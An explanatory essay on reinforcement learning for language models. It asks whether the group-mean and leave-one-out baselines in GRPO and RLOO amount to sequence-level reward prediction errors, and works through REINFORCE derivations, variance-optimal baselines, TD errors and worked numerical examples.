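# Group-mean baselines in GRPO and RLOO as sequence-level reward prediction errors

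## What are a baseline, a value estimate and a reward prediction error?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) are methods for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from scores for what it did. In both methods, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, and it is now commonly used to train models to reason through mathematics and code. RLOO comes from work by Kool and colleagues in 2019. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to training language models on human preferences in *Back to Basics* (2024).

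A score minus an average looks very much like a reward prediction error, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to describe how animals learn. Deciding whether it is one requires distinguishing three similar concepts. A baseline is any number that a training rule subtracts from the reward. A value estimate approximates how much reward to expect. A reward prediction error is the reward received minus such an estimate. A number can work as a baseline even if it is a very poor estimate of the expected reward, so the subtraction alone does not show that there was a prediction.

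### The model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, so a language model is a policy. We write this policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The situation is the prompt $x$, and the action is the completion $y$, meaning the whole response. The probability that the model produces $y$ when given $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which equals the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

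One can also treat each token as a separate action, with the text so far as the situation. Ahmadian and colleagues argue against this for language models because the grader scores only full responses, so no token in the middle earns a real reward. Both descriptions are in use, and the difference matters once a method predicts reward partway through a response.

The grader returns a single number for the whole completion, the sequence-level reward $R(x,y)$. The grader is sometimes a second network trained to imitate human preferences and sometimes a program, such as the unit tests and exact-match checks that Verma (2026) mentions in *What Broke & Why*. Such a program often gives 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one.

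Because the drawing of tokens is random, one prompt leads to different completions and different rewards. The average over all the completions that the model might write, each weighted by its probability, is the value of the prompt:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

With 0/1 rewards, the value $V(x)$ is the model's success rate on the prompt, $p$. If a model solves a geometry problem on 30 percent of its attempts, the problem has value 0.3 for that model at that point in its training. After a few thousand more updates, the value might be 0.8. We can't observe $V(x)$ directly, but we can estimate it by averaging the rewards of sampled completions or by training a model to predict it.

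### The REINFORCE update, and what a baseline does to it

Training is supposed to push $V(x)$ up. The oldest recipe for doing so with a policy of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For one prompt and one sampled completion it changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small positive step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ has one entry per weight and gives the direction of change that most increases the log-probability of this particular completion. The bracket sets how far the weights move along that direction, and whether they move forwards or backwards. Lambert, in the online chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, glosses the two factors as which direction makes the action more likely and how good the action was. The number $b$ is the baseline. (REINFORCE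 is an acronym, probably built backwards from the word, and the reward with its baseline taken off is the "Offset Reinforcement" in it, as Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.)

Why the logarithm? The slope of the value with respect to the weights is $\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a sum over every possible completion, which nobody can compute. But $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, by the chain rule, so

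$$\nabla_\theta V(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own completions, so we can approximate it by sampling. REINFORCE with $b = 0$ therefore already moves the weights, on average, in a direction that increases expected reward.

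Subtracting a baseline might seem to spoil this. It does not, as long as $b$ does not depend on which completion the model happened to sample. The extra term that $b$ brings into the average update is, up to sign and step size,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_y\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] &= b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \\
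&= b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities of all completions sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The condition on $b$ lets us move it outside the sum in the first line. Sutton and Barto (2018) add in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that the baseline may even be a random number, provided it does not vary with the action.

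A baseline can reduce the noise in the updates. Suppose a grader gives 10 points for a wrong completion and 11 for a right one. Without a baseline, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of everything the model writes, with a multiplier of 10 or 11. Since the probabilities have to sum to 1, these pushes compete, and over very many samples only the one-point difference has a lasting effect. With a baseline of 10.5, the multipliers are $-0.5$ and $+0.5$. The average update is the same, but each update is about a twentieth of its former size. Sutton and Barto found that REINFORCE learned much faster on a toy corridor problem with a single learned number as the baseline.

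They also point out that the baseline should be high where every action does well and low where every action does badly. For a language model, this suggests a separate baseline for each prompt, near 0.9 for a problem that the model nearly always solves and near 0.1 for one that it nearly always fails. An estimate of $V(x)$ is the natural candidate, and a good estimate usually makes a good baseline. However, the proof does not require the baseline to estimate value, so zero, 7 and the exact success rate all give the same expected update.

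### Critics, bootstrapping and the temporal-difference error

One way to get a value estimate is to train a second network to produce it. This network is a critic. It takes a prompt, or a prompt plus the part of the completion written so far, and outputs the reward that it predicts for the finished response:

$$\hat V_\phi(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid s_t\big]$$

where $s_t$ is the text after $t$ tokens of the completion, $s_0$ is the bare prompt, and $\phi$ stands for the critic's own weights. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 method that early systems for learning from human feedback relied on, uses a critic of this sort. The critic is typically another copy of the language model, with a prediction at every token, and that makes it expensive. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that PPO has to hold in memory at once: the one in training, a frozen reference copy,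 the reward model and the critic.

Sutton and Barto use "critic" only for a value function used for bootstrapping, so a learned network that only supplies a baseline would not count. But in writing about language models, "critic" means any learned value network.

Bootstrapping is the use of one value prediction as part of the target for another. Suppose the critic makes a prediction at $s_t$ and needs something to compare it with. It can wait for the end and use the return $G_t$, the total reward that actually followed. That is a Monte Carlo target. Or it can take one more step and use the reward from that step plus its own next prediction:

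$$\text{Monte Carlo target: } G_t \qquad\qquad \text{bootstrapped target: } r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards; in language-model training it is usually 1. Sutton and Barto describe bootstrapping as learning "a guess from a guess". In their example, a driver expects to be home in 30 minutes, but after 25 minutes is still stuck on the highway and expects another 25, for a total of 50. A Monte Carlo learner can't correct the original estimate of 30 until the driver gets home, whereas a bootstrapping learner can start moving it towards 50 while the driver is still in traffic. But this correction relies on a second guess, which may also be wrong, and Ahmadian and colleagues criticize PPO for the resulting bias.

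The gap between the bootstrapped target and the earlier prediction is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

In words, the TD error is the reward at this step plus the change in predicted reward from one step to the next. In Lambert's example, a short completion ends with a reward of 0.73, and the critic's prediction rises from 0.45 through 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 to 0.73. With no discount and no reward before the end, the TD errors are 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, so most of the increase in predicted reward comes early in the response. When the reward arrives, the TD error is zero because the critic already predicts 0.73.

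### The reward prediction error

A reward prediction error is simpler to state:

$$\delta = R - \hat R$$

where $R$ is the reward received and $\hat R$ the reward expected. The formula leaves open where $\hat R$ comes from and over what stretch of time it applies, and different theories fill these in differently. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a model of animal conditioning in the early 1970s that treats a whole trial (a light, say, followed by food) as one unit. In the notation of Sutton and Barto, its error on trial $t$ is

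$$\delta_t = R_t - \hat v(S_t, \mathbf{w}_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of signals present on the trial and $\mathbf{w}_t$ holds the strengths the animal has attached to them on earlier trials. Nothing that happens within the trial enters the formula. The TD error has the same general form, but the comparison is made from moment to moment. Sutton and Barto therefore class TD errors as a special kind of reward prediction error, and note that neuroscientists who use the broader term usually mean TD errors.

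In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in response to an unexpected drop of juice, stop responding to the juice once a light reliably precedes it, and fall below their resting rate when the juice does not follow the light. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski showed in 1996 that TD errors follow the same pattern. Neuroscientists who study learning from reward now widely accept that these neurons signal a reward prediction error.

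### The advantages in GRPO and RLOO

GRPO and RLOO have no critic. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ completions, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the group itself supplies the baseline. The reward minus the baseline is the completion's advantage, an estimate of how much better it did than the model does on average for that prompt. In GRPO the baseline is the group mean $\bar r$:

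$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

This is the version without scaling, which some later variants use. GRPO as DeepSeek published it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{scaled}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. It appears, for example, in *ClawGym II* (2026), which applies GRPO to AI agents.

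RLOO leaves the completion's own reward out of its baseline and averages only the other $G-1$:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The leave-one-out mean meets the condition in the proof above. The other completions are drawn separately from the model, so their average reward does not depend on which completion came up in position $i$; *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the short derivation. The group mean does not meet the condition, because it includes $r_i$. But when GRPO leaves out the scaling, the second equality shows that the leave-one-out advantage is a fixed multiple of the group-mean advantage, 8/7 in a group of eight, so the two differ only in the length of the step.

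Both methods give every token of a completion the same advantage. GRPO also uses clipping and a KL penalty, but neither affects whether this advantage is a prediction error. Clipping, which comes from PPO, removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion on the same batch of samples. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. RLOO usually includes this penalty in the reward, which changes the reward that is compared with the baseline but not how the two are compared.

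### Eight completions, three of them correct

Suppose a model samples eight completions for one mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. Three are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other five get 0. The group mean is $3/8 = 0.375$, so each correct completion has an advantage of $1 - 0.375 = +0.625$ and each wrong one has an advantage of $0 - 0.375 = -0.375$. The advantages sum to zero, as deviations from a mean always do.

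| | Correct completion (3 of 8) | Wrong completion (5 of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Group mean | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| GRPO advantage, unscaled | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| GRPO advantage, scaled (σ ≈ 0.484) | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 |
| RLOO advantage | +0.714 | −0.429 |

The advantages in the unscaled row resemble prediction errors. On a problem that this model gets wrong more often than right, a correct completion has a larger advantage, in magnitude, than an incorrect one. If all eight completions had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, much as a dopamine neuron's firing doesn't change when a fully expected drop of juice arrives. The resemblance is close enough to take seriously, but it could still fail in several ways.

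### Where the comparison could fail

*Is the group mean a value estimate?* GRPO is usually presented as a method that does without a value model, as in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026). But *CoRPO* (2025) treats the group mean as an estimator of the true expected reward, and Ahmadian and colleagues call the leave-one-out mean "akin to a parameter-free value-function". These descriptions are compatible if one can estimate a value without learning a function that outputs values. An estimate from eight samples is imprecise, though. A model whose true success rate on the problem was 0.3 or 0.5 could easily produce the 0.375 in the example.

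*Does a prediction error need TD learning?* GRPO and RLOO compare one reward with one average, once per completion. Unlike TD learning, they use no sequence of predictions and no bootstrapping. Neuroscientists usually use "reward prediction error" to mean the TD error, which would seem to exclude both methods. The wider definition in Sutton and Barto, which also covers the Rescorla–Wagner error, would not exclude them. The disagreement is therefore partly about the definition and partly about which features of the dopamine findings depend on moment-to-moment prediction errors.

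"Expected" can mean "anticipated beforehand", or it can refer to a statistical expected value, which doesn't have to come before the outcome. The group mean fits the second meaning much better. When the light comes on, the monkey already expects juice because of what happened on earlier trials. In the example, however, the program can't compute the mean of 0.375 until it has graded all eight completions, and in GRPO the reward being compared with the mean is one of the eight used to calculate it.

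*Is the scaled advantage still a reward prediction error?* An unscaled advantage is a difference between two amounts of reward, so it has the same units as the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation removes those units. In the example, the correct completions get a scaled advantage of $+1.29$, although a reward between 0 and 1 can exceed an expectation in the same range by at most 1.

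## How did baselines enter policy-gradient learning, and were they meant as predictions?

Baselines entered policy-gradient learning as predictions of reward. Richard Sutton proposed them in his 1984 doctoral thesis under the name "reinforcement comparison", "reinforcement" being a common word for reward at the time. The learner estimates the reward it is about to get, then learns from the difference between the actual reward and that estimate. Researchers later proved that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and argued that the best baseline is the number that makes the updates least noisy, which can be far from any prediction of reward.

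### An estimate of upcoming reward

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, describes Sutton's experiments with a single artificial neuron that had two possible outputs and received a reward immediately after each choice. REINFORCE with reinforcement comparison beat every other algorithm Sutton tried. According to Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton expected the benefit in tasks with "unbalanced" rewards and suggested the average reward as an intuitive comparison, but gave no analytical reason for it.

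In Williams's own words, the learner maintains an adaptive estimate of "upcoming reinforcement", which it forms from past experience. Call this estimate $\hat r_t$. For a neuron that outputs $y = 1$ with probability $p$ and $y = 0$ otherwise, the weight on an input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r_t - \hat r_t)\,(y - p)\,x$$

The first bracket is the "offset reinforcement" in REINFORCE's name. Williams gives a running average as one common way to compute the estimate:

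$$\hat r_t = \eta\, r_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\hat r_{t-1}$$

The constant $\eta$, above 0 and at most 1, sets how quickly old rewards fade. With $\eta = 0.1$, the latest reward makes up 10 percent of the estimate, the one before it 9 percent, the one before that 8.1 percent, and so on. A little rearranging gives

$$\hat r_t = \hat r_{t-1} + \eta\,(r_{t-1} - \hat r_{t-1})$$

and the bracket is now the offset reinforcement from the previous trial. So the same difference does two jobs. If the learner expects 0.5 and gets 1, the difference of $+0.5$ makes the chosen action more likely and also raises the expectation to 0.55. This second equation has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule for an animal that meets one unchanging signal on every trial. It is hard to see what else to call the difference but a reward prediction error.

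GRPO and RLOO still use advantages to update the policy, but they have no stored expectation to correct, because they sample a new group and compute a new average each time they revisit a prompt.

Williams requires the estimate to be computed without the current output or the current reward. The running average meets this condition because it stops at the previous trial. Williams needed the condition to prove that the average update follows the gradient, not because a prediction should come before the thing it predicts. GRPO's group mean breaks the condition because it includes the completion's own reward.

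The baseline can also depend on the current input, which Williams mentions as a more sophisticated option. A separate baseline for each prompt suits a language model better than a single running average. If training alternates between a problem the model solves 90 percent of the time and one it solves 10 percent of the time, the running average settles near 0.5. Subtracting it from the reward gives about $+0.5$ for a routine success on the easy problem and about $-0.5$ for a routine failure on the hard one.

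Sutton's idea survives in the textbook by Sutton and Barto as the gradient bandit algorithm. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one in which the learner repeatedly picks from a fixed set of actions and gets a reward at once. The algorithm keeps a preference $H(a)$ for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities $\pi(a)$ with a softmax, which gives actions with higher preferences higher probabilities. After choosing action $A$ and receiving $R$, it changes every preference:

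$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,(R - \bar R)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a = A] - \pi(a)\big)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average of the rewards so far, and $\mathbb{1}[a = A]$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest. An above-average reward raises the preference for the chosen action and lowers all the others. With two actions, this is Williams's rule for a neuron with a constant input, apart from a factor of two in the step size. GRPO without scaling does much the same, with completions as the actions. However, it adjusts shared network weights instead of a separate preference for each action, and it averages the rewards within one group instead of all the rewards so far.

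### What Williams could not justify

Near the end of the 1992 paper, Williams writes that the analysis "offers no basis for choosing among various choices of reinforcement baseline", since the theorem holds equally well for all of them. But Williams also calls it an inescapable conclusion from experiments that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning and sometimes changes what the learner ends up doing.

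Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 2. With a baseline of zero, the learner reinforces whichever action it picks, as with the grader that gave 10 or 11 points. If it happens to pick the worse action many times in a row, that action can become so probable that the learner hardly ever tries the better one. Williams describes this as a biased random walk with some chance of ending at the worse action. With a baseline of 1.5, picking the worse action gives a multiplier of $-0.5$ and makes it less likely, so every update moves towards the better action whichever one the learner samples.

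As Williams points out, though, 1.1 or 1.9 would do this just as well. Any number between the two rewards works, so the example supports a baseline of roughly the right size but doesn't show that it should equal the expected reward. Williams reports a similar failure for a neuron that searches over a continuous range of outputs. When rewards are never negative and the baseline is zero, the width of the search can shrink to zero before the search reaches any local maximum of the reward.

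### The least noisy baseline

If the average update is the same for every baseline, one sensible way to choose among them is by how much noise they leave in the update. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) treats the baseline as a control variate, a much older statistical technique. Suppose we want the average of a noisy quantity $f$ and can only estimate it by sampling. If we know the exact average of another quantity $\varphi$ that tends to rise and fall with $f$, we can average $f - \varphi$ instead and add the known average back, which cancels much of the noise. For REINFORCE, $\varphi$ is the baseline times the gradient of the log-probability, and its average is exactly zero, so there is nothing to add back. On this account, the baseline is there to reduce noise and does not have to resemble the expected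 reward.

We can work out the best choice in a few lines. Write $g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and add up the variance of the update over all the weights:

$$\text{Var}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2\big] - \lVert \nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert^2$$

The second term does not contain $b$. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]}$$

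The variance-minimizing constant baseline $b^*$ is an average of the rewards weighted by each completion's squared gradient norm, which is roughly how strongly the completion affects the model's parameters. Greensmith and colleagues also prove that any other constant $b$ adds $\mathbb{E}[\lVert g\rVert^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance. The ordinary average reward, which is the value, minimizes the variance only if the squared gradient norm and the reward are uncorrelated.

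The reward and the squared gradient of the log-probability can be very strongly correlated. For example, a policy might have two actions and one adjustable weight, the log-odds of choosing A. If action A always gives a reward of 1, action B always gives 0, and the policy currently picks A 90 percent of the time, its value is 0.9. The gradient of the log-probability is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ when the policy picks A and $-0.9$ when it picks B, so the rare action has a squared gradient 81 times as large. Peter Dayan solved the general two-action case in 1990. Like the value, the optimal baseline is a weighted average of the two expected rewards, but each reward is weighted by the probability of the other action. Here that gives $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$.

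| Baseline | Update after A (90% of the time) | Update after B (10% of the time) | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 (least noisy) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 (the value) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |

With a baseline of 0.1, the update is 0.09 whichever action comes up, so its variance is zero. The true value is the worst baseline in the table, giving 64 times the variance of an update with no baseline.

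The multipliers also show that a baseline need not be a prediction. With the value as baseline, the expected success gets $1 - 0.9 = +0.1$ and the surprising failure gets $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$, as a reward prediction error should. With the baseline that minimizes variance, the expected success gets $1 - 0.1 = +0.9$ and the surprising failure gets only $0 - 0.1 = -0.1$. An engineer who cared only about variance would, in this case, choose a signal that is large for what the policy usually gets and small for what it rarely gets.

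The formula carries over to language models, and *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) repeats the point that the mean reward, though widely used, is not the optimal constant baseline. But the two-action case is extreme because the wrong action is also the improbable one. A language model can write a huge number of completions, and any single long one is very improbable whether it is right or wrong. I therefore expect the link between reward and gradient size to be weaker for language models, although it could still be strong on a particular prompt. *Variance Reduction For Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* reports that the optimal baseline can be arbitrarily better than the value, as in the table, but that the two usually reduce variance by similar amounts.

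The variance-minimising baseline did not replace the average reward in practice. Williams already knew in 1992 that the two differed, and noted that the variance-minimising baseline was harder to estimate. In Dayan's simulations, using it sped up learning only slightly. A designer may therefore choose the expected reward because it is easy to estimate and works well enough, without any interest in prediction itself.

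Weaver and Tao also give a variance argument for using the average reward as the baseline. For learners that act indefinitely and discount later rewards, they proved that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In a three-state test problem, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to very nearly the average at 0.99. Language-model training usually has a discount factor of 1, but the result does not justify the group mean there, because the theorem depends on a long stream of rewards, most of which arrive too late for the current action to affect them much. A completion that earns one reward at the end, treated as a single action, is an immediate-reward problem, which is the setting where the swapped weights arise.

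### Several samples for the same input

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the path from REINFORCE to methods with a critic. A critic can supply a separate baseline for each situation, but it also has to be trained. Sampling several times from the same input makes the critic unnecessary.

This idea has more than one origin. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) traces the leave-one-out estimator to Salimans and Knowles in 2014 and to later work by Kool and colleagues, who credit Mnih and Rezende (2016) with using the mean of the other samples. Language-model researchers usually cite a workshop paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, which trained a network to plan short round trips through 20 points, the travelling salesman problem. The network generated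 each route as a sequence, much as a language model generates a sentence, and the score was the length of the trip. Kool and colleagues had practical reasons for sampling several routes per map. The part of the network that processes the map has to run only once for all of them, and the other routes supply an unbiased baseline without extra sampling. In their tests, sampling several routes per map reached the same performance with less data than sampling one.

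A year later, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), by the same authors, described the baseline in terms much closer to prediction. The paper introduces the baseline as a way to reduce variance, then explains that it compares each sample's score with an estimate of the expected score from the other samples. The difference estimates the advantage. Because the method never draws the same sample twice, the samples are not independent, and the method has to reweight the other samples to keep the estimate unbiased. RLOO as used on language models draws samples independently, so it needs only their plain average.

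Ahmadian and colleagues also gave variance reduction as the reason for RLOO's baseline. They compared it with a moving average of all rewards during training, which is the closest alternative to Williams's estimate. They judged the leave-one-out mean much more effective because it is computed at every step from the model's current samples for the prompt. Its drawback is the time needed to generate the extra completions.

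They favor reducing variance when this leaves the average update unchanged, but think it is not worthwhile when it adds bias from the critic's mistakes. In their case against PPO, they argue that high variance is not much of a problem for a model that has already had extensive training. Such a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are less erratic than those of a network that starts from random weights. To test this, they varied how heavily PPO relied on bootstrapping. The reward fell steadily as bootstrapping increased, and the version without any did best. On the 2024 benchmarks, the plain policy-gradient method without bootstrapping beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which its responses were judged better. These benchmarks tested models such as Llama and Pythia on summarization and dialogue, so the numbers are now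 mainly of historical interest.

GRPO had a different motive again. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao and colleagues describe PPO's critic as a baseline that reduces variance. They object that it takes extra memory and computation, and that it may be hard to train well because it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last. GRPO avoids both problems by using the average score of several answers to the same question as the baseline. They sampled 64 answers per question, and reinforcement learning raised their 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Those gains helped make GRPO popular, but they are weak evidence about the baseline itself, because they come from comparing the model before and after all of this training.

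Shao and colleagues offer another reason for subtracting the group mean. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same question, which show which answer is better but don't fix a zero point for the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question would leave their ranking unchanged, so a raw score of 6 can be excellent on one question and poor on another. Subtracting the group mean removes this arbitrary offset by making the mean the zero point for that question. This purpose doesn't require predicting the reward, although the expected score for the question would be an equally good zero, and the group mean estimates it. The reason doesn't apply when a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because that scale already has a fixed zero.

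## Is the group mean a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value?

The group mean is an unbiased Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value if the model samples the prompt's completions independently and each reward depends only on its own completion. With eight completions the estimate is rough, but its error adds little noise to training. Most of the dispute concerns groups in which every completion gets the same reward. If we leave those groups out, the means of the remaining groups are systematically too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones.

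### How precise is the estimate?

With 0/1 rewards, sampling and scoring a completion is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The group mean is the share of heads in $G$ tosses. Its average and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbb{E}[r_j] = p, \qquad \text{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\text{Var}(r_j) = \frac{p(1-p)}{G}$$

The first result holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The second also needs independence, since only then do the variances of the separate rewards simply add up. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between a group mean and the true value:

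$$\text{SE}(\bar r) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{G}}$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.177 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.229 | 0.162 | 0.115 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.150 | 0.106 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

If a model solves a problem half the time, getting only two correct completions in a group of eight is not unusual. Sampling four times as many completions only halves the standard error. For very hard prompts, the standard error is small in absolute terms but large relative to the value. At $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, it is three and a half times the value, and the group mean can't fall between 0 and 0.125.

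The group mean also estimates the prompt's value only under the version of the model that generated the completions. Trainers often make several updates from the same batch of completions, and the model changes with each one. In the training runs of *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model generates 16 completions for each of 512 prompts, and the trainer then makes 16 updates before sampling again. By the last update, the group means estimate the prompts' values under a slightly older version of the model.

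### The completion's own reward

The other $G-1$ rewards in a group add up to $G\bar r - r_i$, which is why the RLOO advantage is a fixed multiple of the unscaled GRPO advantage:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{(G-1)\,r_i - G\bar r + r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The unscaled GRPO advantage is $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. For a correct completion in the earlier example, it is $7/8 \times 0.714 = 0.625$.

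The factor of 7/8 has a simple meaning if we read the baseline as an expectation. Suppose $p = 0.3$ and a particular completion is correct. The other seven rewards average 0.3 over many groups, but the mean of all eight averages $(1 + 7 \times 0.3)/8 = 0.3875$. If the completion is wrong, the mean of all eight averages $(0 + 7 \times 0.3)/8 = 0.2625$. In both cases the group mean has moved one eighth of the way from the true value towards the reward that GRPO compares it with. The resulting error is on average one eighth too small:

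$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i - \bar r \mid r_i\big] = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - p), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[A_i^{\text{RLOO}} \mid r_i\big] = r_i - p$$

The RLOO advantage is an unbiased estimate of the prediction error computed from the exact value, and the GRPO advantage is a slightly shrunken estimate of it. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calls the GRPO version "technically" biased because of this shrinkage, but says the bias does little harm because it rescales every advantage by the same constant.

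### What the imprecision costs

An error measured from the exact value, $r_i - p$, has variance $p(1-p)$. In RLOO, the baseline has a variance of its own, $p(1-p)/(G-1)$. The baseline and the reward are independent, so the two variances add:

$$\text{Var}\big(A_i^{\text{RLOO}}\big) = p(1-p) + \frac{p(1-p)}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\;p(1-p)$$

Estimating the value therefore adds 33% to the variance of the error in groups of four, 14% in groups of eight, 7% in groups of 16 and less than 2% in groups of 64. These increases are small because the reward itself is so noisy. At $p = 0.5$, every reward lies 0.5 away from the value, so the reward's variance is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The leave-one-out mean of seven rewards has a standard error of 0.19, which adds only $0.19^2 \approx 0.04$ to that variance.

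The model learns from the whole update, though, in which each error multiplies the gradient of a completion's log-probability. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyze that update in the version without scaling and with the leave-one-out mean. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of completion $i$, they show that the update for one prompt is an average over all pairs of completions:

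$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(g_i - g_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

Statisticians call this kind of average over pairs a U-statistic, and they have known how its error behaves since the 1940s. Eight completions form 28 pairs. If three completions are correct, 15 pairs match a correct completion with a wrong one, and the other 13 contribute nothing because their rewards are equal. The formula contains no expected reward, so someone could reasonably conclude that GRPO compares completions with each other and predicts nothing.

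The pairwise formula still uses a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value. It gives exactly the same update as the formula with a baseline. If we fix one completion and average over everything the model might have written as its partner, $r_i - r_j$ becomes $r_i - p$. The partner's reward is therefore a single-sample estimate of the value, and in a group of two it is the entire leave-one-out mean. However, the pairwise formula does show that the estimate never has to exist as a separate quantity, since a programmer could train a model this way without computing an average reward anywhere.

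From the pairwise form, Zhou and colleagues derive the mean squared error of the update, which is its average squared distance from the true gradient. For one prompt, this error is the sum of two terms. The first is the error of an update that uses the exact value as its baseline, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. The second is a remainder of order $1/G^2$, which they consider negligible at the 64 completions per question in the original DeepSeek work. They also prove that, as groups grow, no other baseline that depends only on the prompt can do better, assuming that the squared length of the gradient is uncorrelated with the reward. The two-action policy for which a baseline of 0.1 beat the true value of 0.9 violates that assumption.

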